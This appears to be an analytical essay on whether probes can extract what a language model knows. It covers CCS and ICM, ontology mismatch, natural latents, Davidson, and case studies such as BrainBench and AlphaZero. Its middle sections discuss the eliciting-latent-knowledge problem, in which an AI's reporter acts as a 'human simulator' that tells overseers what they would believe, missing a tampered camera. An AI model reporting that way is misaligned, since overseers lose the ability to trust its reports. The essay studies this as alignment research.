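Even with a short list, the plan treats a model's confident answer to a question with no known answer as a sign of knowledge. Canavan and colleagues tested whether confidence is a reliable sign, using their mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, such as the claim that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and value judgments scores in between.

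They measured success by relative confidence, the share of the total spread in scores that comes from the maths. Let G be the scores on maths solutions, P the scores on political claims, μ the average of each set, and X an equal mixture of the two sets. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²

Var is the variance, which increases as scores lie further from their average. Suppose half of the maths solutions score 1 and the other half score −1, so μ_G = 0 and Var(G) = 1. Relative confidence then depends on the political scores as follows.

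| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 3 | 18% |

In the last row, the method has learned to tell politics from maths, which gives the two sets very different averages.

No method reached 60% without labels for the task itself, although some distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones well (AUROC above 0.8). If the political and maths scores have the same average, a result below 60% means that the political scores are spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores. The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated the two sources, while bootstrapping sorted the maths well but was overconfident about politics.

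Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods separated the two kinds of text by source because they contrast so sharply. Value judgments also differ from unknown facts. A model may be confident about a value judgment because it recognises a political stance, but a claim about an unmade compound doesn't express one. Still, the result shows that a label-free probe can be confident when there is nothing to know, so a probe's confidence on unknown questions is weak evidence that it has found the model's knowledge.

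Statements about invented things are a closer match. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) wrote sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", about which a model can't know anything. Ordinary probes, which can only output "true" or "false", often classified these sentences confidently as one or the other. A two-way probe for human belief could likewise return a confident answer about a melting point, even if the model represents that people have no idea what it is.

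An output of 0.5 is hard to interpret too. CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so a probe that inconsistently gives 1 to both texts also comes out at 0.5. Roger found that CCS probes often made this mistake on questions outside their training set, and their loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Burns considered this less important, since a developer can include the superhuman questions in the training set. But a linear probe that reads 1,024 activations, as on UnifiedQA, can fit almost any labelling of 100 questions. The developer therefore learns very little from the probe's confidence on its training questions, and needs to keep some unknown questions out of training to test it.

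Models seem to represent the difference between having an answer and not having one. Across 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a distinct third signal for statements that are neither true nor false. Canavan and colleagues trained their comparison probe with correct labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for the value judgments, and it also separated the two well.

This suggests a stricter version of Burns's test. Alongside real compounds that nobody has made, the developer could ask about compounds with invented names that correspond to no structure. The developer would know that those questions have no answer without knowing any melting points. A candidate would pass only if it gave confident answers about the real compounds and uncertain ones about the invented compounds. This should remove many features that give confident answers to everything, including those that guess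 from how a name sounds. But a simulated agent that knew chemistry and believed the dyslexia myth would still pass.

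## Can knowledge that does not fit human concepts have a readable truth direction?

A truth direction separates true sentences from false ones, so it can only reflect knowledge that bears on a sentence the model reads. If the model holds that knowledge in concepts humans don't have, it has to translate between those concepts and the words of the sentence, then store the result in its activations. A linear probe can't do the translation because it only computes a weighted sum of activations.

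A model's activations can determine whether a statement is true even when no single direction separates true statements from false ones. As a toy example, suppose two activations, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and a statement is true exactly when they are equal.

| a | b | Statement | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | True | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | True | w₁ + w₂ |
| 1 | 0 | False | w₁ |
| 0 | 1 | False | w₂ |

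Whatever weights w₁ and w₂ the probe uses, the two true cases have the same total score as the two false ones, so the true cases can't both score higher than the false ones, or both lower. A linear probe therefore can't read the answer, even though the activations fully determine it. If a later layer compares a with b and stores the result, that layer has a truth direction. Burns's argument from prediction gives a reason to expect such a layer when the answer helps predict the text.

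### Four situations

How much translation a question needs depends on how the model's concepts relate to ours.

| Situation | Example | What a truth direction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts, unknown answer | Does this unmade compound melt below 100 °C? | The model works out the answer |
| Human concept, foreign variables | Is the diamond in the vault? (The model tracks what occupies each point in space.) | The model also computes the human concept from its own variables |
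| Concept people lack but could learn | Does this water carry cholera bacteria? (Nobody has heard of bacteria.) | People first need words for the concept |
| Human concept that fits nothing | Does iron contain more phlogiston than rust? | Nothing would suffice, because the question has no definite answer |

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals lost a substance called phlogiston when they rusted, and that fuels lost it when they burned. If asked whether iron contains phlogiston, they would have said yes. Modern chemistry has no such substance, so one could answer no. But one could also take "contains phlogiston" to mean "can still combine with oxygen", which makes the answer yes, and nothing in chemistry determines which reading is correct.

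The same question can belong to different rows for different models. The melting point, for example, needs little translation only if the model represents melting much as a chemist does. People can also come to share a concept they lacked, as chess players did when they learned some of the concepts that researchers extracted from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

### Ontology mismatch

An ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats ontology mismatch, where a model's ontology differs from ours, as a central obstacle to learning what the model knows.

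Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the predicted footage looks fine even if the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

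The reporter's task is easy if one of those variables stands for the diamond's location, and harder if the predictor represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't expect such a clean difference in practice. A model might also use concepts more abstract than ours, for example by forecasting how a society will change without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which people can't recognise the model's internal variables as abstractions at all. They also think it possible that language models mostly use human concepts that researchers have not yet located.

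*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier exercise on the same problem, works through a mismatch in a world simple enough to describe exactly. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbours. In the exercise, the model tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large square, ten million cells wide and ten million high. From these counts they have developed three concepts:

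- Still life is a pattern that doesn't change.
- Soup is a patch that keeps changing unpredictably.
- Gliders are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally.

The model then has to use foreign variables to answer a human question such as "Will this area be soup or still life in 100 frames?" The people in the exercise also lack the concept of a glider gun, a pattern that produces gliders indefinitely, and take it for ordinary soup. An honest translation of the model's prediction into their concepts would be that a billion gliders are about to emerge from some soup. They would consider this almost impossible, and the translation would not explain why it was going to happen. A probe could therefore recover the consequences of a concept that people lack without recovering the concept itself.

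### The direct translator and the human simulator

A reporter trained on human answers could learn to work in either of two ways. A direct translator uses the predictor's own picture of events:

1. The predictor works out the values of its variables, such as what is at each point in space.
2. The translator converts them into human terms. It searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable "where the diamond is" to "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country".
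3. It answers the question from that variable.

A human simulator uses only what a person could see:

1. The predictor works out the same values and predicts the camera footage.
2. The simulator discards everything except the footage and the list of actions.
3. It works out what a person who saw these would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the Game of Life, the translator checks whether the cells in an area change. The simulator counts the live cells and infers what a person would conclude from the counts. They disagree even about a blinker, a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. The cells keep changing but the count stays at three, so a person who sees only the count would think the blinker is a still life, a pattern that never changes.

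Training on human answers doesn't separate the two reporters if people can tell what happened in every training example.

| What happens to the diamond | In the training data? | Direct translator: is it in the room? | Human simulator: is it in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows a false image | No | No | Yes |

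If the data did include some false images, and people labelled them "yes", the simulator would fit the data better than the translator.

Better labels help only to a limited extent. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that copied an ordinary observer would get some of these examples wrong. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would recognize every trick a human operator could devise. It would fail only when the AI exploited something those concepts don't cover, such as an unknown way to corrupt a computer's memory. AI assistants could help people learn the missing science before they label the data. However, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain the folding to biologists, so the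 predictor could continue to rely on science that people don't understand.

### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

If training favours the simpler of the two reporters, it should at first sight produce the translator. The translator only has to specify how the predictor's variables represent each human concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a way of reasoning with it.

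But the simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, whereas the translator's grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and ours. Suppose the simulator takes 100 units to specify, and each layer of abstraction between the predictor's variables and ours adds 30 units to the translator. The translator is simpler with three layers, at 90 units, but a fourth brings it to 120, and training would then tend to find the simulator. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this growth in principle, though they note that the physical world has only finite complexity.

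The simulator may take even less additional learning in a language model, which already needs a detailed picture of how people think to predict what they write. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* makes a similar point about its example. The model has to learn the rules of the world to predict well, and human concepts to understand the questions. Connecting the two through the observations takes little more learning, while a direct translation between them has to be learned as well.

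Developers could instead favour reporters that need little computation. This seems to help the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work out its answer from the footage. But looking up answers is also slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them. Rewarding speed can even favour the simulator. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided, so a simulator that answers as soon as it can predict this belief will finish before the translator.

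Another idea is to check whether answers are consistent across situations. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a simulator will report tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious. A more elaborate reporter could learn to give answers that pass these checks too. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. Label-free search has the same limit, because a coherent set of popular beliefs can pass every logical test.

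None of this shows that training would produce a simulator. The method behind the argument is to reject any proposal that fails in even one conceivable case, however unlikely. Even by this standard, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution.

### An opinion nobody held before

The human simulator weakens the main advantage of questions on which people have no opinion. Burns planned to reject the human-belief feature because it would be near 50/50 on such questions. That works for a feature that records opinions people already hold. But a simulator predicts the opinion people would form if they saw the evidence, and that opinion can be confident even if nobody has considered the question.

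Suppose a compound that nobody has made breaks down into a liquid at 95 °C without melting. A chemist who watched a sample in a glass tube would see a solid turn into a liquid and conclude that the compound melts below 100 °C. A model that represents the molecules breaking apart has the information needed to reject that conclusion. A feature that tracks what the chemist would conclude assigns full confidence to the claim that the compound melts below 100 °C, so its CCS loss is zero, the same as for a feature that tracks the truth.

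Such a rival would be right about most compounds, because experiments usually don't mislead the people who run them. Most of its errors would come where appearances are deceptive. The blinker and the tampered camera are further examples.

A label-free search doesn't train a reporter on human answers, so it doesn't directly reward copying them. It could still return only human opinion, depending on what the model has already computed. A feature that tracks what researchers will conclude helps a model predict scientific papers, since their conclusions appear in the text. Translating its representation of the molecules into the word "melts" may not help when that would contradict the researchers. The model could then have a readable direction for the simulated opinion but none for the truth.

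### Why good feedback does not guarantee honesty

As Friedl and colleagues proved, training on feedback can produce a human simulator even if the feedback is always right. Their theorem counts an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. In symbols, y is an honest answer to a question about a variable Y if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o)

where Pr is the probability in the system's own picture of the world and o is what the system observes. Honesty differs from truthfulness. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that happens to be false.

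Besides an evaluator who is right in training but wrong in some other situation, the theorem has three assumptions:

- The system earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess about the truth.
- Training is indifferent between systems that perform optimally on the training situations, which means that as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.
- The system's picture of the world contains the same variables as the real environment, and the system isn't mistaken about what it observes.

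The proof compares two goals: giving the most probable true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. A system that always gives the evaluator's answer still performs optimally in training, so a training process that does not favor either goal may produce it. In the diamond example, the two reporters agree on both rows in the training data but disagree on the case with the tampered camera.

A known preference for direct translation would avoid the result, but an unknown preference gives developers no guarantee. The argument about complexity also suggests that a preference for simplicity could work against direct translation.

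The theorem assumes shared variables, so it covers only cases where people and the system have the same concepts. The risk of a simulator therefore exists even without an ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they leave mismatch out, and ask what an honest answer would be when a variable maps to nothing in the system's world. Their definition doesn't provide one. If the system's picture of the world contains no phlogiston, it assigns no probability to iron having more of it than rust, so no answer can be the most probable.

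### When a translation must exist

These arguments assume that the two ontologies might be very different, but there is also a mathematical case for expecting some concepts to carry over from one to the other. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's.

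Suppose a machine cuts two cards from one sheet of coloured paper, and someone writes the result of a separate coin flip on each card. A person explains the cards by the colour of the sheet. This latent satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Once the colour is known, one card says nothing more about the other, since the coin flips are independent.
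- Redundancy means that each observable is enough to determine the latent. Either card alone reveals the colour.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose an AI has no concept of colour and instead explains the cards by which of six machines made them. Machines 1, 3 and 5 use red paper, and machines 2, 4 and 6 use blue. The machine number also satisfies mediation, because the cards are independent once you know it. The theorem then guarantees that the person's concept is a function of the AI's. In this case, odd numbers mean red and even numbers mean blue.

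The two cards always match in colour, but their colours vary independently given the AI's latent. Two colours that vary independently can't always match unless neither varies, so the AI's latent must fix the colour. The same proof works for any latent that satisfies mediation.

The guarantee doesn't hold in the other direction. The machine number can't be read from either card, so it lacks redundancy, and a person who knows only the colour can't recover it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have the guarantee. The AI could use a complete description of either card as its latent, since both satisfy mediation. A concept that is certain to be a function of whichever one the AI uses must therefore be readable from each card alone.

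Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for error, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

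This result applies most directly to human questions that must be answered from a model's variables when those variables don't match human concepts. If "diamond" is a natural latent over ordinary glimpses of diamonds, a model that predicts those glimpses as we do, and fully accounts for what they have in common, must contain the information needed to compute that latent. But the result falls short of establishing a readable truth direction in several ways.

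According to the theorem, the AI's latents determine the human one, but the function that maps them to it may not be linear. For example, the two activations a and b determine whether they are equal, but equality is not a linear function of a and b. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

A small average error can also hide a serious failure. If tampering occurs in one situation out of 1,000, complete uncertainty about the diamond in that situation adds only 0.001 bits to the average error. A human concept could translate almost perfectly by this measure and still be undefined when tampering occurs, which is the case that matters.

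The assumption of equal predictions is also a problem. A superhuman model is useful because it predicts some things better than people do, and even a small difference can matter. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents watching a channel that carries a one-million-bit message. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, but one agent's natural latent contains the whole message while the other's is empty. The post notes that these agents intuitively expect very different things, so the measure may be at fault. It also shows that latents built by one particular method stay similar when predictions are similar, though the bound is weak.

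The assumptions also explain why the theorem offers little help with concepts that people lack. If two people who live streets apart catch cholera from the same pump, someone who blames bad air has no concept that explains why both fell ill. Mediation therefore fails for that person's concepts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that "bacteria" can be built out of them. It also doesn't guarantee that phlogiston can be built out of the concepts of modern chemistry, because the two theories disagree about observations. Chemists who believed in phlogiston expected metals to lose something when they rusted, but rusting metals gain weight.

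*Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that a network's ontology could in principle have no faithful mapping to ours, but argues that this is unlikely because researchers already find recognisable concepts inside networks. This is reasonable evidence about current models but weaker evidence about future ones, since today's language models learned from human writing and might have picked up human concepts from it.

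### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and denied that a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or a set of languages that translate into one another. A scheme completely different from ours would then be a largely true language that we can't translate.

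He objects that we don't understand what "true" means for a language independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to state the condition under which each of its sentences is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. If we can't supply a translation, we have no grounds for calling the foreign sentence true.

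One reply is that small differences could add up. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and speakers of Saturnian might be able to translate Plutonian, even though we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. A developer who asked a familiar AI to explain a less familiar one would have the same difficulty.

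Davidson's argument applies less well to the inside of a neural network. It concerns speakers who hold sentences true, and a network's internal variables are not sentences. We can also recognise that a network has learned something without translating what it has learned. For example, MuZero wins games, and a predictor that anticipates footage from a tampered camera must represent the tampering somehow. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes the argument itself, claiming that Davidson equivocates when he infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

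His account of partial failure is more useful here. He argues that local breakdowns in translation make sense because we can describe them against a background of successful translation. Relativity changed what physicists mean by "simultaneous", but they can explain the change in ordinary language. This is a reason for optimism that a model could explain concepts people lack but could learn, provided it shares enough other concepts with us, though the explanation might be long.

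An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If a companion with good eyesight points at a ketch and says "yawl", he is more likely to be using the word for another type of boat than to have misjudged the position of the mast. But the interpreter judges what is right by their own beliefs. A developer who interpreted activations by maximising agreement with human beliefs would choose the human-belief probe over the truth probe on the dyslexia question. Davidson leaves room for errors that we can explain, but we may not be able to explain a superhuman model's disagreements with us.

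He also concludes that no general principle can decide whether a disagreement lies in beliefs or in concepts. In the phlogiston case, we can say that the old chemists had a false belief about a substance that doesn't exist, or a partly correct belief about what we now call combining with oxygen. CCS rewards a confident "yes" or "no" regardless, so it might settle on either reading, or on what an eighteenth-century chemist would have said. A probe that can also output "neither" would suit such questions better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal of this kind, but they tested it on invented names. Nobody seems to have tested whether a similar signal appears for a concept that people use confidently but that has no place in the model's own picture of the world.

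## Has anyone recovered knowledge from a model that people did not have?

Researchers have recovered some new knowledge from models. Language models have predicted experimental results better than experts, and researchers have found chess ideas and a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease by studying the activations of other networks. But nobody seems to have shown that a search without labels can determine whether a sentence is true when no person could judge it at the time.

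A model can also add to human knowledge by writing something out, such as a proof that people can check. The five tests in this table cover knowledge that is harder to extract.

| Test | Which case it concerns | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a blogger's gender | Near the no-opinion case: people have weak hunches | None |
| Predicting neuroscience results | Near the no-opinion case: experts have weak hunches | None |
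| Predicting which AI research idea works better | No-opinion case, plus one bias that experts share | 6,000 measured outcomes |
| Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero | Unfamiliar concepts, plus some mistaken rules of thumb | None from people |
| Finding a sign of Alzheimer's in a DNA model | No-opinion case: nobody had looked for the link | Patients' diagnoses |

### Guessing who wrote a blog post

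ICM's clearest success beyond human ability was on the pairs of blog posts. A Llama model picked the man's post 79.7% of the time with labels from ICM and 80.5% of the time with correct labels. The five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, picked it 60% of the time. This time the consistency rule did not reveal the correct answers, because it only excluded contradictory answers about the same pair.

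However, most of this ability was available just by asking. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for plain prompting, which left a gap of 15 percentage points for ICM to close. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026, plain prompting gave about 75% and correct labels about 78%, a gap of 3 points. They aren't sure why their numbers differ from the earlier ones, but they suspect the prompt format. The original prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so when the prompt already ends in one, they tend to predict a number instead.

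Simple bootstrapping closed the remaining gap. ICM's official code did worse than plain prompting, since its label accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. The model is better than people at this task, but we can no longer learn much from the test about whether ICM can bring out hard-to-reach knowledge.

It is also an imperfect example of a question on which people have no opinion. The annotators answered every question and were often wrong. Some errors may have been guesses, and others may have come from shared stereotypes about how men and women write. The answers were already known, because the bloggers had stated their gender.

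### Predicting neuroscience results

Hardly anyone knows an experiment's result before it is published. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used this to build a test called BrainBench. They took 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts from 2023, and neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result, such as a decrease in a brain region's activity instead of an increase. The task is to pick the real abstract.

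Language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%.

The method used no labels. It calculated each model's perplexity on both versions, which measures how much a text surprises the model, and took the less surprising version as the model's choice. For a text of t tokens,

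perplexity = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. Like CCS, this compares two texts of which only one is true. But it uses the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a probe could find a truth direction for these results.

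Luo and colleagues checked in three ways that the models had not simply memorised the abstracts:

- They compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorised text has an unusually low perplexity for its complexity. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts didn't.
- The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as preprints before training ended.
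- A small model that they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, also beat the experts.

The compression check is weak evidence, because it also showed no sign of memorisation for articles known to be in some models' training text. The model trained from scratch is much better evidence, because the researchers controlled its training text.

A model could still get help from the abstract, because the scientists who wrote the background section already knew the result and may have led up to it. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, either as evidence about the brain or as a hint about the result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excel at BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require reading an abstract as a scientist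 would.

The correlation between how hard items were for a model and how hard they were for people was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. If the models had been predicting what neuroscientists would guess, the same items should have been hard for both. The low correlation is therefore some evidence against a feature that records opinions people already hold.

A high score on BrainBench is not evidence against a human simulator, because the benchmark counts the published result as correct even if it would fail to replicate. A model that predicts what researchers will conclude from their data would score as well as one that represents what is true of the brain.

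Luo and colleagues also further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles, without labels, which improved its score by 3%. This result slightly supports Burns's hope that developers can bring out a model's knowledge by adjusting its training.

### Predicting which research ideas work

A harder test removes the results from the text. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its rules. The task is to predict which idea did better on more of the benchmarks in the paper it came from. Jiaxin Wen, who also led the work on ICM, and his co-authors consider BrainBench easy by comparison, because even a small fine-tuned model scores over 80% on it.

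To keep the answers out of the training data, they made sure each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training cut-off for their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their system could look up related papers, but only ones from before that date.

Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores raises the experts' total to 27. The system's lead of seven pairs over the majority vote and two over the best individuals is weak evidence that it outperforms experts. On the full test set, which the experts didn't take, the system was 77% accurate.

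The researchers also tested the system on 33 comparisons from projects that had never appeared online, and it got 21 right. This test guards against leaked answers better than any of the others, but someone guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

This system needed labels. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time without them and 77% of the time after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. Other leading models of the time, also without labels, did about as badly as GPT-4.1 had before training. These models saw each pair in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. The scoring may therefore understate what the models knew without this training.

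Training on the 6,000 outcomes probably both brought out knowledge that GPT-4.1 already had and taught it something new. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the outcomes alone were not enough to produce GPT-4.1's result. GPT-4.1 is generally more capable, and its original training data included more recent research.

The labels came from experiments rather than people's opinions, so they didn't carry human misconceptions. Developers could do the same with melting points by training a model on compounds that chemists have measured and asking it about ones that nobody has made. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models trained on outcomes match or beat much larger general models. When such outcomes exist, a developer may not need a label-free method, even if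 nobody knows the answer to the new question.

There was little expert consensus to copy. On average, an expert agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. This suggests the experts shared a few hunches, but the hunches didn't help.

The experts did share one bias. When the worse of two ideas was more mathematically complex, its complexity often misled them but not the system. This is a small example of a model avoiding a mistake that specialists make, although the model had correct outcomes to learn from.

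The task would be a good test for CCS or ICM because experts perform at chance on it, a model trained with labels can do much better, and the true outcomes are available for scoring.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

All the models discussed so far learned from human writing. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, so it is useful for studying whether a model's concepts match ours when it hasn't learned them from us.

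In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They took some concepts from the chess engine Stockfish, which has formulas for features such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. A program can calculate each concept from the board, so they could label about 100,000 positions without human labellers.

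Many of the concepts were easier to read from AlphaZero's activations than from its board input, so the network's computation had made them more accessible. As a control, the researchers trained probes to predict random numbers, to check whether the probes could fit anything. Early in training, the value of the pieces best explained the network's judgment of a position, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

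Finding human concepts in AlphaZero is encouraging for anyone worried about ontology mismatch. Recognisable concepts in language models might come from human text, but AlphaZero was not trained on any. However, the probes recovered the concepts only incompletely, and a probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. The probes also searched only for concepts people already had.

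### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the concepts that were missing from that list. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late.
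2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction in the activations along which the chosen line scored higher at every step, using as few activations as possible.
3. They tested whether each concept could be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves in positions that showed the concept, trained on some of these positions and then tried others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
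4. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept from directions common in AlphaZero's own games, and then from directions common in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always did better, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.
5. They turned the surviving concepts, fewer than 2% of the candidates, into puzzles for four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

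The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept and three or four concepts per player. The reported percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
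| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 correct answers to 24 of 52. But every player saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there is no comparison with players who only practised. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

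In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move by the opponent, and then brought it back. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster approved of the idea after seeing it. On this concept, the grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans before studying them and two out of four afterwards.

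Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess, but the players lacked a sense of when they apply. They had been taught to get the king to safety early and not to trade a queen for lesser pieces, and AlphaZero often breaks both rules. Part of what they learned from it was therefore an exception to a rule they believed, which makes this partly a test of misconceptions. The novelty filter can't separate new knowledge from corrected misconceptions, because it only measures which directions human games tend to activate.

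One concept, using extra space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn, shows how hard it is to unlearn such a rule. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in a puzzle afterwards.

### What this implies for a readable truth direction

The chess study is the best evidence so far that a direction in a network's activations can encode knowledge that experts lack. The study also used no human answers. It compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it preferred less, much as a contrast pair compares "Yes" with "No".

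A concept direction in AlphaZero sorts chess positions and lines of play. It is not a truth direction, because AlphaZero doesn't process sentences and so its activations contain nothing that could mark one as true or false. Schut and colleagues note that communicating such concepts may require new language. They avoided the problem by giving grandmasters puzzles as examples and letting them work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

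A similar approach might work for a language model that represents melting with a concept chemists don't have. Developers could find a direction in its activations, collect compounds that score high on it and let chemists study them. The chemists might learn to predict melting points better without being able to say what they had learned. They would have to name the concept before anyone could write a sentence about it to test with a truth probe.

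The method also has a narrower aim than label-free elicitation, because it looks only for what explains AlphaZero's moves. It can't find something the network represents but doesn't use to choose moves. It also searches only for linear directions, so it would miss any concept the network stores in a more complicated form.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

In biology, the most direct example comes from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente. The company trained it on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

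Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, then investigated what these predictions were based on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the activations contained both methylation and the length of each fragment, as shown by probes trained with labels. Goodfire identified which information the predictions relied on with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

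Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, but had not systematically tried it for Alzheimer's. Fragment length was a familiar concept and only its link to Alzheimer's was unknown, much as chemists understand what a melting point is before they know the melting point of a new compound.

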